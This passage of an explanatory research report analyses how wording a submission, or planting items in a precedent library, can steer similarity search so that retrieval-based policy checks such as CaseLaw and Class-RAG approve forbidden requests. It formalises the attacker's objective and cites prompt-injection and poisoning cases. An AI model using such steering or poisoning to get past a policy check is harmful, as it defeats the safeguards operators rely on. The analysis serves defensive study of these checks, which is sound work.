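# How crafted inputs exploit similarity search to pass policy checks that rely on retrieved precedents

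## How a policy check decides by looking up similar cases

A policy check is an automated step that allows, refuses or escalates a request or a piece of content under a written policy. Social platforms run such checks on posts, companies on expense claims, and developers of image generators on users' prompts. Some of these checks work by precedent. They search a store of past decisions or rules for the entries most similar to the new item and use those entries to guide the verdict.

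Two requests can be very similar and still deserve opposite verdicts. An attacker may try to exploit this by wording a request to resemble permissive past cases or, if able to add to the store, by putting such cases there for the search to find. If the search returns them, the check may approve something the policy forbids.

The *submission* is the new item being checked, and the *library* is the store of past cases. A *precedent* is a case in the library together with the decision it received. A *lenient* precedent ended in approval, and a *strict* one ended in refusal or restriction. *Steering* means wording a submission so that the search returns lenient precedents instead of strict ones. *Poisoning* means placing misleading items in the library so that later searches return them.

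Suppose a company's expense checker allows small gifts to business partners but forbids any gift to a public official, and the policy counts employees of state-run bodies as officials. One employee claims 45 euros for a gift basket for the purchasing manager of a private hospital, after the yearly contract review. A colleague files the same claim with one word changed, "public" instead of "private". The company should pay the first claim and refuse the second.

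Commercial products already come close to this. The software vendor Nutrient describes an AI approval task that checks a request's data against uploaded policy documents, looks for missing information and recommends an approval option. The running example adds a library of past claims to such a tool, an idea borrowed from content moderation.

### Turning text into a ranked list

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training and the text in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents that seem relevant and adds them to the input before the model answers or decides. In a precedent-based check, these documents are past verdicts or rules.

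The search needs a way to compare texts that share a meaning but few words. An embedding model supplies it by converting each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and training arranges these lists so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One of the systems described below uses 768 numbers per text. No single number has a readable meaning, but the list as a whole works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the angle between two arrows gives a measure of likeness. Most systems use the cosine of that angle. For embeddings *a* and *b*:

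$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. A score of 1 means both arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

In a toy example with three numbers per embedding, the public-hospital claim is (9, 4, 2), an approved gift to a private clinic is (9, 4, 0), and a refused dinner for a ministry official is (5, 1, 8). The clinic case scores 97 / (√101 × √97), or about 0.98, and the ministry case scores 65 / (√101 × √90), or about 0.68. The search therefore ranks the approval first, although only the refusal shares the claim's decisive fact.

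Real systems do this for thousands of stored items and keep the *k* items with the highest scores, which is called top-k search. They often use approximate methods that skip most of the comparisons. The score depends only on the two texts, not on whether the stored case ended in approval or refusal.

### Three published designs

The simplest way to reach a verdict from retrieved cases is to take a vote among them. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They tested it mainly on posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators sort into four levels from safe to high risk.

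Before CaseLaw searches for similar cases, a dedicated model called NoteCap condenses the post into a fixed set of fields. NoteCap copies the suspicious passages word for word, typically six to eight sentences or fragments, and adds a statement of the core claim in roughly 150 to 200 words, a topic, a subtopic and the type of expression. It also includes text from images and speech from videos. An embedding model converts this digest, rather than the original post, into a vector, and the search retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000.

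Each stored case has its own similarity threshold. A retrieved case casts one vote for its label only if its cosine similarity to the new post reaches that threshold. Lu and colleagues set the thresholds on a validation set, weighing violations caught against safe posts wrongly flagged, and they set higher thresholds for cases whose risk is only implicit. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting cases have the higher average similarity wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

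After the search, the check decides by a vote among the retrieved cases that clear their thresholds, without using a language model or a written policy. The library stores a rationale with each case, but only for auditors. Suppose that nine of the sixteen cases nearest to the public-hospital gift claim clear their thresholds, of which seven are approved gifts to private clients and two are refused gifts to officials. The claim then passes by seven votes to two.

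*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design from Meta, leaves the decision to a language model. It screens prompts sent to generative AI products. In the main version, its library holds 3,484 safe examples and 3,566 unsafe ones, each with a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation written by a larger model. For every new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. It adds all four, with their explanations, to the input of a classifier fine-tuned from the open model Llama-3-8b. The classifier was trained to output its verdict first, followed by the examples behind it and its reasoning. In use, it produces only one token, and the probability that this token is "unsafe" serves as the risk score.

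Class-RAG ranks by straight-line distance (L2), while CaseLaw uses the cosine. Both give the same order for embeddings scaled to length one, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*). The fixed quota matters more. If the company had built its expense checker this way, the model would always receive two approved and two refused claims, so no wording could keep every refusal out of the input. Wording could still change *which* refusals the model receives, and if both were for minibar bills, the model would have little basis for refusing a gift to a public hospital.

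The remaining design retrieves rules, whereas the others retrieve cases. It comes from a simulated military checkpoint where drones and ground robots take orders in plain language. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026) described the first version. An operator types a command, and the search picks the three most relevant rules. A language model then drafts a plan from the command, those rules and the current position of every machine. Before any machine moves, the same model, given a different prompt, judges whether the draft complies with policy and returns success or failure with an explanation.

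In the paper's example, an operator orders all machines to the east gate, although a rule requires at least one machine at every gate. The model can avoid the forbidden move if the search adds that rule to its input, but Solanki and colleagues point out that it might otherwise obey and leave the other gates unwatched. The expense checker, which retrieves only three rules, could make the same mistake if its search ranked the ban on gifts to officials fourth, behind rules on gift limits, receipts and client hospitality.

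Retrieval in the April version matched words and character strings, not embeddings. To study planted rules, *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, July 2026) switched to embeddings of 768 numbers and cosine similarity over a library of 60 rules. The judge now compares each rule in the model's input with a verified copy of the library and fails the mission if it finds a rule that does not belong. This works only while the verified copy is kept out of the attacker's reach.

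### Why operators want the policy in the library

Policies change more often than models do. A company may extend its gift ban to the relatives of officials, or a platform may decide that a certain kind of complaint is acceptable after all. A fine-tuned classifier then needs new labelled data, retraining and a new release. Chen and colleagues say this takes several days to weeks, while editing the library takes minutes to hours. They also argue that keeping several libraries for different products costs less than building several models.

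On I2P++, a set of image prompts unlike Class-RAG's training data, the system scored 0.229 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.791 after Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples to the library, without any retraining. Some of those examples came from the same source as the test prompts, so the gain is better evidence of how fast a check can adapt to a known kind of content than of how it would handle content nobody has collected yet.

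Lu and colleagues tested how well systems adapt to a change of policy. They wrote four exemption rules, including one for factual discussion of a specific individual, which changed the correct labels of 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. They gave CaseLaw the new policy as relabelled cases. Its precision, averaged over the four risk levels, fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. These are the developers' own figures on their own benchmark. Their version of Class-RAG, which also has an editable library, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, so an editable library alone does not guarantee that precision will hold up when the policy changes.

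Retrieved material can also supply distinctions that a general model could not have learned. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether drugs are necessarily bad. A model without retrieved guidance labelled the question harmless. The operator's policy treats such rhetorical questions as a risk, and the retrieved guidance contained that rule. The example does not show how often retrieval helps.

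*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) measured the effect of precedents more broadly by giving models the five nearest earlier cases from the same Reddit community. In three evaluations with the full list of rules held fixed, precedents raised the model Jev's score for the exact outcome by 5.2 to 22.2 points, while another model, Laya, gained much less. Precedents also worked poorly on their own. In large communities, a compact version of Jev given only precedents reached the right outcome for 90.0% of the items that broke no rule but just 26.5% of those that did, so it leaned towards letting items through even without an attack.

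This convenience has drawbacks, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge some of them: a check of this kind is only as good as the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of its library. An edit also takes effect within the hour, with no retraining or new release, even when the wrong person makes it.

### Two places where an outsider can act

The submission is easier for an attacker to reach than the library of past cases. Anyone who can file a claim or publish a post writes the text that the search compares with the library, so they can try to influence the result without any other access. Further access helps because someone who knows the embedding model can compute similarities themselves, someone who has seen the library knows which lenient cases to target, and someone who can resubmit can learn from each refusal. Ordinary office procedures often allow resubmission. In Nutrient's approval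 task, for example, when an approver sends a form back for rework, the AI evaluates the resubmitted version rather than the original.

Steering is subtler than lying or prompt injection. A steered claim can state every fact correctly, including that the hospital is public, and surround that fact with wording that resembles past approvals. An employee who writes "private hospital" when the hospital is public is lying, and the lie would fool a human reader just as well. Prompt injection hides an instruction in the claim for the model that reads it, and works without any search. In CaseLaw, a steered post's wording affects the search only indirectly, because the search compares NoteCap's digest of the post, not the post itself.

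Tampering with the library usually requires more access than crafting an input. The attacker in the July paper by Solanki and colleagues can add rules and knows the embedding model and the rules' categories, but cannot alter existing rules, intercept commands or access the model's weights. They name a compromised upstream data feed, an untrusted operator and the supply chain as ways to gain this write access.

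An outsider can also gain write access to a library through an ordinary software flaw. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the security firm Codewall used an automated agent to attack Lilli, the consultancy's internal AI system. Through SQL injection, a type of database flaw known since the 1990s, the agent gained read and write access to the production database and reached 3.68 million document chunks that the system uses to produce answers. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of learning about them. Codewall sells offensive security testing, and an independent analyst, Edward Kiledjian, judged that its account overstates what it demonstrated. Lilli is a research assistant with no policy check, so the case is relevant only to how an outsider might gain write access.

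Some libraries are also designed to take in material from the public. CaseLaw records the posts it handles in a separate log. Moderators audit a sample from time to time, and a batch may enter the library once the recorded labels match the moderators' judgement in at least 95% of the sampled cases. A post by a user with no write access can therefore become a precedent. If the expense checker worked this way, a public-hospital gift that it approved by mistake could enter the library in a batch that passed its audit, and then count in favour of approving the next similar gift.

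### An attack assembled from separately studied parts

A limited search of preprints, the wider web and news reports found no documented case of anyone manipulating a precedent-based policy check, and no study that follows a crafted submission from the similarity search to a wrongful approval. Researchers have examined the steps of such an attack separately, so the claim that they would work together is an inference.

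The nearest real attempts were made in courts, and both used prompt injection rather than targeting a similarity search. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* recounts that in July 2026 a litigant in Connecticut hid instructions to AI systems in a motion, using tiny white type on a white page. The court used no AI on filings, so no AI read the instructions, but the judge sanctioned him anyway. Two attorneys in Brazil had earlier tried something similar in a labour court that does use an AI system on filings. The system flagged the passage before its model processed the document, and in May the court fined them 10% of the sum in dispute.

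Research mostly treats attacks on queries and attacks on document collections separately. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reviews studies of the two under different headings. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against poisoning, assumes that nobody crafts the queries, and tests collections in which 5% to 30% of the content is poisoned. A defence can therefore do well against one kind of attack without having been tested against the other. Protecting against one may even increase exposure to the other. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) summarises work by Yu and colleagues in which retrieving worked examples before answering made models more robust to altered inputs, but possibly more vulnerable to tampering with the examples.

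*PolicyGuard* (2026) comes closest to an adversarial test of a complete policy check, but its check does not search for precedents. It places a verifier between an AI agent for airline customers and the agent's actions. On 24 tasks, simulated users falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request or that earlier steps were complete. In another variant, the data returned by the agent's tools contained a false approval note. Every variant pushed the agent towards forbidden actions, but agents with the verifier still did substantially better than those without it. In their July study, Solanki and colleagues include the search and the library, but they count a mission as failed once a planted rule reaches the model's input, regardless of what the model then decides.

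## When similarity search favours the lenient precedent

To steer the check, an attacker must first get a lenient precedent ranked highly. The public-hospital claim showed that the ranking can favour an approval even without an attack, because cosine similarity reflects how alike two texts are overall, while the gift policy depends on one fact about the recipient. An attacker has the least work to do in cases like this, where the ranking is already wrong.

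### An invented example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first measures how strongly a text is about client gifts, and the second measures how strongly it suggests that the recipient is a public official, the feature the policy forbids. The values here are invented, and real embeddings have no single number for a policy feature.

The library holds an approved gift to a private clinic at (1, 0) and a refused gift to a ministry official at (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length one. For a submission (*x*, *y*) of the same length, the cosine reduces to a sum of products:

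$$\text{similarity to the approval}=x,\qquad \text{similarity to the refusal}=0.6x+0.8y$$

The approval ranks first whenever *x* is larger than 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, which simplifies to *y* < *x*/2. The ranking changes at (0.894, 0.447), where both similarities are equal.

| Submission | Similarity to the approval | Similarity to the refusal | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.99 | Refusal |
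| (0.894, 0.447) | 0.89 | 0.89 | Tie |
| (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.82 | Approval |

The policy forbids the gift whenever the recipient is a public official, however little of the text mentions this, but in the example the refusal ranks first only when the second number exceeds half of the first. A claim that describes the contract review, the delivery and the contents of the basket, and mentions the public hospital once, might be at (0.95, 0.31). A shorter claim about the same gift might be at (0.70, 0.71). Both claims are truthful and should be refused, but only the shorter one has the refusal as its nearest case. A sender could also choose the longer wording on purpose.

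If the company had also stored a refused gift to a public clinic at (0.95, 0.31), the tie with the approval would move to about (0.988, 0.157), and far fewer forbidden claims would be closer to the approval than to a refusal. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the decisive fact the embedding preserves and on which cases the library holds near the claim.

### How much of one fact survives in an embedding

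Embeddings lose details even from short texts. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested embedding models with 404 short queries on 3,024 image captions averaging about 31 word pieces. The best model scored 86.6 out of 100 on a measure that rewards ranking relevant captions near the top, while people scored 97.8. A common error was to match part of a query but miss its condition, so that "purple flower" brought up purple butterflies. Ranking a gift to a private hospital as the best match for a gift to a public one would be the same kind of error.

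Training can make a model more sensitive to details but less accurate on other tests. When the researchers trained a small model on keywords from captions, its score rose from 78.9 to 88.6, but its score on a separate test with video titles fell from 69.9 to 61.6. The model had begun to give too much weight to secondary terms, such as a television show's season number, and too little to the show's name. An embedding model tuned to react to the word "public" might likewise return a refused permit for a public car park when given a claim about a gift.

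The problem grows when a text contains many facts. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing up to about fifty things the person likes. Each query asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their first 100 results. BM25, an older method that scores shared words and weights rare ones more heavily, came close to a perfect score. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced the embedding models' failure and relates it to many attributes crowding out the relevant one in a single vector. An expense claim with forty details, only one of which determines whether it should be approved, has much the same structure.

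Word matching can also fail, because it can miss synonyms. On a small version of LIMIT with 46 profiles, Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the embedding model Qwen3's score fell by 38.9%. A search for shared words would connect two claims that both mention a "public hospital" but might miss a refusal that calls the recipient a "municipal clinic".

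Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Weller and colleagues consider a library of *n* items and ask how many numbers *d* an embedding needs if some query must exist for every possible set of *k* results. They also require a margin: every item in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every item outside it. The condition is

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

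The left side is the number of possible result sets. Each set needs its own query vector, the margin keeps these vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in a space of *d* dimensions.

For a library like CaseLaw's, with 40,000 cases, 16 results and a γ of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 58 dimensions. Current embedding models have hundreds or thousands. The formula understates the real need, since in one test by Weller and colleagues even vectors optimised directly for the task needed about 4.5 times the minimum. Here that would be about 260 dimensions, which current models can still provide, so the theorem does not explain why a check of this size would miss a refusal.

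The more likely cause is what the models learn. The small version of LIMIT fits into 12 dimensions, yet models with far more could not solve it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) likewise notes that geometric capacity sets only an upper limit on what single-vector search can do. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that extra training on their own benchmark barely helped models with one vector per text, while models with several improved substantially. A model that reads the text can easily find the facts. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly.

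CaseLaw offers the closest measurement on a real moderation library. Lu and colleagues used the same embedding model to embed 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts as raw text, as summaries by a language model, and as the structured fields from NoteCap. Precision for safe posts is the share of posts labelled safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe posts that were labelled safe. The last column follows from the recall on unsafe posts.

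| Text that the system embedded | Safe posts: precision / recall | Unsafe posts not caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 66.0% / 68.8% | 354 |
| Summary only | 73.0% / 74.5% | 275 |
| Structured fields | 85.6% / 88.0% | 148 |

These figures measure the search and the vote together, but only the embedded text differs between the rows, so the difference must begin at the search. With raw text, the system missed more than a third of the unsafe posts, although nobody had tried to deceive it. A summary helped less than the fields did, perhaps because it drops the exact words that make a post risky, whereas NoteCap copies them. Lu and colleagues developed NoteCap and trained it on 100,000 annotated posts, so another operator could not expect the same gain from simply splitting a text into fields.

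Raw text does badly for reasons other than length. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on CoPro, a public collection of image prompts that pairs unsafe prompts with safe rewrites. The CoPro examples in the Class-RAG paper are single sentences. On the safe prompts, raw text reached 61.0% precision and 66.9% recall, while structured fields reached 85.4% precision and 88.4% recall.

Some pairs in such a collection may be impossible to separate. Chen and colleagues give a training example in which a text about a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel is labelled unsafe, while one about a surgeon's confident hand manoeuvring a scalpel is labelled safe. In the stored explanations, the first is unsafe because it might encourage self-harm and the second is safe because it is neutral and professional, but nothing in the wording supports this difference. A better embedding cannot separate such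 texts if the labels do not follow a consistent distinction.

### Negation and exceptions

Policies depend heavily on words such as "not", "unless" and "except". NevIR, a benchmark for negation in search, uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking succeeds on 25% of pairs, but a model that ignores the negation scores zero because it puts the same document first for both queries.

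*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended the tests, and most embedding models did worse than random. DRAGON, from the same family as the model that Class-RAG uses for its search, succeeded in 6.8% of pairs. The best model with one vector per text reached 39.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that read both documents alongside the query, reached 77.3%, and people score 100%. The kind of search that a precedent library uses therefore fails much more often on these tests than a model that reads the cases.

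Extra training raised an embedding model's negation score to about 50% but made it worse at ordinary search. On a standard test of how highly a model ranks relevant documents, the version with the best negation score got 0.06 out of 1, while a version chosen to balance both aims got 0.20. Embedding models trained on NevIR also did not improve on queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. Many policy exceptions have this form, such as a rule that gifts are acceptable for all business partners other than officials.

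Newer embedding models have not removed the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents so that they supported the opposite of an original claim, leaving the rest of each text unchanged. They then compared the scores that each search method gave the two versions, across 63,372 pairs. Among pairs where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher 83.9% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model that CaseLaw uses, did so 58.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Across all pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's two scores typically differed by only 0.01.

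This does not show that BM25 can detect negation, because the queries were the general topics of an older benchmark, and an edit may have removed words that a query contained. The edits were also imperfect. One of two human reviewers judged that only 58% of the sampled edits had fully removed the support for the original claim. For a precedent search, the tiny difference in scores matters more than the percentages. If reversing a claim moves the score by 0.01, other differences between two cases, such as the type of gift or the length of the text, can easily determine which one ranks higher.

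Contradicting evidence can be hard to find even when a search is meant to find it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) studied search for biomedical evidence and reported that one design found supporting evidence well but failed on contradicting evidence.

Weak handling of negation can pull a refusal towards a harmless claim as easily as it pulls an approval towards a forbidden one. It favours leniency because of how approvals are written. A careful approver might note that a recipient "is not a public official and the ban does not apply". Because this note uses the ban's vocabulary, it moves the approval's embedding towards claims that the ban covers. In the two-dimensional example, the approval's second number would rise although the forbidden feature is absent. The approvals that best document why a ban does not apply could therefore be the most misleading precedents.

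### Labels out of balance

If the search cannot separate approvals from refusals within a topic, its results depend on how many of each the library holds. Suppose the expense library has eight approved client gifts for every refused one. A search that ignored the decisive fact and returned 16 of these cases would return about 14 approvals and 2 refusals on average. A library that collects past decisions would tend towards such a ratio, because most routine claims probably comply with policy.

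Lu and colleagues measured the effect by changing the proportions of CaseLaw's four risk labels while keeping the library at 40,000 cases. They report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, averaged over the labels. It was 83.8% when every label had the same number of cases. It fell to 81.8% when the most common label had twice as many cases as the rarest, to 76.5% at four times as many and to 69.3% at eight times. Recall for the label that the system recognised least often fell further, from 76.6% to 51.4%.

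They advise operators to keep the labels balanced, since a common label can win votes because many cases carry it rather than because those cases are relevant. They do not report which label was most common in each test, so the figures show that imbalance causes errors but not how many were wrongful approvals. An excess of refusals among the precedents could do comparable damage by causing wrongful refusals.

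Class-RAG's fixed quota keeps the numbers of retrieved approvals and refusals equal, but an imbalanced library can still affect how closely those examples match the submission. A library with thousands of approvals and a few dozen refusals will usually contain an approval that closely resembles the submission, while the nearest refusal may be about something else.

### Near-duplicate cases

A balanced library can still give one past decision too much influence. If an employee files the same claim for a gift basket every month and reviewers keep approving it, the library holds a dozen nearly identical approvals after a year. A search that finds one will usually find the others. If the first approval was a mistake that reviewers then copied, that mistake could account for 12 of the votes in a vote among 16 cases.

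Lu and colleagues tested case libraries with the same size and label proportions, and found that the average F1 fell from 83.8% with no near-duplicates to 81.8% when 25% of the cases were near-duplicates, 76.3% at 50% and 69.5% at 75%. They recommend adding cases that offer something distinct, since many similar cases can repeat the same labelling error and outvote the others.

Replacing distinct cases with copies also reduces what the library covers, which could explain the fall by itself. A comparison with the test of library size suggests that crowding contributes too. CaseLaw reached an F1 of 78.4% with 20,000 cases, but only 76.3% with 40,000 cases that formed 25,616 distinct groups, even though the larger library covered more distinct content. The two tests were not designed for this comparison, so the gap of about two points is only weak evidence.

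This can matter even when the library contains no errors. If the search retrieved twelve correct approvals of gifts to private clinics and four correct refusals of gifts to public hospitals, a majority vote would favour approval. The search would have retrieved the approvals because the claims look alike.

### Gaps in coverage

A top-k search always returns *k* cases, even if none of them is relevant. If the company has never refused a gift to a state-run museum, the closest cases in the library may be approved gifts to private galleries. CaseLaw's thresholds offer some protection, but an approved case that differs from the new one only in the decisive fact can still meet its own threshold.

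Larger libraries leave fewer gaps. When Lu and colleagues increased the library from 1,000 to 40,000 cases and kept the proportions of labels the same, the average F1 rose from 64.0% to 83.8%. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 cases added 5.4 points of that gain, so even 20,000 cases did not fully cover this single area of content.

Class-RAG's test on I2P++ shows what happens when a library covers the wrong content. Chen and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The classifier gives each prompt a risk score, and an operator chooses the score above which to flag prompts. A lower cut-off catches more unsafe prompts, which raises recall, but usually also flags more safe ones, which lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.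 A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. Assigning risk scores at random would give an AUPRC of about the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, so results from different test sets are not directly comparable.

The enlarged library raised Class-RAG's score on this measure from 0.229 to 0.791. Adding just 212 examples, chosen to represent all 1,691, produced more than half of this gain, raising the score to 0.548.

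More surprisingly, the system scored higher with no retrieved examples (0.377) than with the original library, although its training had always included examples. The same happened on Unsafe Diffusion, another set of image prompts, where the score was 0.959 without examples, 0.917 with the original library and 0.985 with the additions. Precedents that do not fit can therefore mislead a check. These scores cover the search and the model's decision together and count both kinds of error, so they do not measure how many unsafe prompts the system would have approved at a given cut-off.

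In one example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt describes a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces inserted into the words. The model received the required two safe and two unsafe precedents, but none had anything to do with the prompt. Two were remarks about old men, one was about a dancer at a festival, and one was about a giggling child.

### Precedents left over from an older policy

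When a policy changes, the stored cases keep the same wording and embeddings, but their verdicts are out of date. Suppose the company extends its gift ban to the relatives of officials. Last year's approved gift to a minister's sister remains in the library, and a new claim for the same kind of gift will match it almost perfectly. A better embedding model would not help, because the old case is the most similar one.

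To measure this, Lu and colleagues included a baseline in which a language model receives similar cases from a library that nobody updates. After the policy change, the model's precision on medium-risk posts fell from 64.6% to 47.6%, and its recall from 63.4% to 47.0%. Averaged over the four risk levels, precision fell from about 65% to 54%.

The old cases account for only part of this fall. A model that received the policy in its instructions and no stored cases also lost precision, from about 50% to 46%, which suggests that the new labels were harder to predict. Class-RAG lost even more precision than the baseline with the fixed library, although Class-RAG's library can be edited. The experiment is therefore consistent with outdated precedents causing harm, but it does not isolate their effect.

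Lu and colleagues also tested the less dangerous kind of policy change, one that added exemptions and so made the outdated cases too strict. The baseline's recall on safe posts fell from 72.2% to 62.1%, meaning it misclassified more of the posts that the new policy allows. If a policy became stricter, the same mechanism would leave outdated approvals in the library, but they did not test this.

The search for outdated cases can have the same weakness as the original search. Lu and colleagues describe a procedure in which moderators look for affected cases using example posts and an embedding search, add a keyword search, and then review the results. If the new rule depends on a detail that the embeddings barely capture, the embedding search may return many unaffected cases and miss affected ones with unusual wording. The keyword search helps only if the moderators think of the right words.

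### Cases that are close to almost every query

Some stored items appear in the results for a great many unrelated queries. Researchers call these items hubs and the phenomenon hubness. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), work from 2010 found hubs in many kinds of data, and later studies found that they impair nearest-neighbour search in areas such as speech recognition and recommendation. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) uses the term non-hub for an item that hardly any search returns. A stored refusal that never appears in the results is of almost no use to a policy check.

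Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. Let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be the embeddings of the stored texts, each of length one, and let *c* be their average. The average similarity between these texts and any direction *u* of length one is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\cdot u = c\cdot u \le \|c\|$$

The two sides are equal only when *u* points in the same direction as *c*, so a text whose embedding points that way has a higher average similarity to everything else than any other text could have. That text will also tend to score well against new submissions if they resemble the stored ones.

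In the two-dimensional example, the average of the approval and the refusal points towards (0.894, 0.447), where a submission would be equally similar to both. Suppose the library gains an approved claim at that position, perhaps a vaguely worded one about hospitality for "partner institutions". For a submission at (0.80, 0.60), the nearest case was previously the refusal, with a similarity of 0.96. The vague approval has a similarity of 0.98, so it now ranks first.

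*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) measured how unevenly searches distribute their results and found that the imbalance grows with the number of dimensions. A few points, called hubs, appear very often, while most appear rarely. The paper warns that hubs can bring irrelevant context into retrieval-augmented systems.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test that ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages from a standard search collection, with ten results per query. With one method of condensing a text into a vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any result. At least 30% had to go unused, because 69,800 places cannot hold 100,000 different passages. But only 2,550 passages filled all those places, appearing about 27 times each on average. Other methods distributed the results more evenly, so this is an example of severe rather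 than typical hubness.

Switching from straight-line distance to cosine similarity does not remove hubs. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a central point can be the nearest neighbour of almost all others even with cosine similarity. The effect is easier to produce within a single topic than across many, because the overall centre of a varied collection may lie in a region with no texts. A general document store may therefore be less vulnerable than a library devoted to expense claims or to one type of harmful post.

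These hubs arise naturally from the data, and *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) distinguishes them from hubs that an attacker builds and plants. None of these studies examined a library of precedents, so it is unknown whether the natural hubs in one would mostly be approvals or refusals. If approvals greatly outnumber refusals, most hubs would be approvals even if the verdict didn't affect which cases become hubs.

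## How a submission can be worded to retrieve lenient precedents

The sender of a claim can change the text that the search compares with the stored cases, but usually cannot change the library's labels, fill its gaps or remove its hubs. If an approval already ranks just behind the nearest refusal, a small change to the text may be enough to move the approval ahead.

Checks that show labelled cases to a language model rely on in-context learning, in which the model uses examples in its input to work out how to label an item, without further training. Most theories of in-context learning assume that the examples are drawn independently. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses the case where a search retrieves the examples, so they depend on the item being labelled. Retrieved examples often help more than random ones, so operators have a good reason to use a search. But because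 the search depends on the item, the sender has some control over which examples the model sees.

### The sender's objective

Let *r* be a request that the policy forbids, such as reimbursement for a gift to the purchasing manager of a public hospital. Let *W*(*r*) be the set of truthful wordings that still make this request. The library consists of lenient precedents *L* and strict precedents *S*, and *s*(*w*, *p*) is the similarity between a wording *w* and a precedent *p*. If the check relies on the single nearest case, the sender needs a wording that satisfies

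$$w\in W(r),\qquad \max_{p\in L}s(w,p)\;>\;\max_{q\in S}s(w,q)$$

Most checks retrieve several cases, so the order further down the list matters too. Let ℓ*ⱼ* be the *j*-th highest similarity between the wording and a lenient precedent, and σ*ⱼ* the *j*-th highest for a strict one. If there are no ties and the library holds enough cases of both kinds, the top *k* results include at least *j* lenient precedents exactly when

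$$\ell_j(w)\;>\;\sigma_{k-j+1}(w)$$

The *j*-th closest lenient case has *j* − 1 lenient cases above it, so it makes the top *k* only if at most *k* − *j* strict cases rank above it. When *k* = 1 and *j* = 1, the closest lenient case must be closer to the submission than the closest strict case. For at least nine of 16 retrieved cases to be lenient, the ninth-closest lenient case must be closer than the eighth-closest strict case.

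Suppose a check retrieves the three most similar cases and follows the majority. The two closest refusals have similarities of 0.93 and 0.85 to the public-hospital claim, and the two closest approvals have 0.91 and 0.88. The top three then contain one refusal and two approvals, so the claim passes. A submission can therefore pass a majority vote even when its closest precedent is a refusal.

The sender's goal is different in other designs. With CaseLaw's thresholds, a wording can also succeed if refusals are retrieved but fall below their thresholds, as long as some approvals still reach theirs. Class-RAG retrieves a fixed quota of unsafe examples, so the sender can only try to make those examples irrelevant. When the system searches rules instead of precedents, as in the military checkpoint, the sender only needs a wording that keeps the decisive rule out of the results.

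### The wording must still carry the request

A sender could easily retrieve approvals by submitting a different claim. The difficulty lies in the condition that *w* belongs to *W*(*r*). Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe RAG with a formula that makes the difficulty visible. With *w* for the submission, *D* for the library, *R* for the search, *P* for the operator's instructions and *F* for the model that decides, it becomes

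$$y=F\big(w,\;R(w,D),\;P\big)$$

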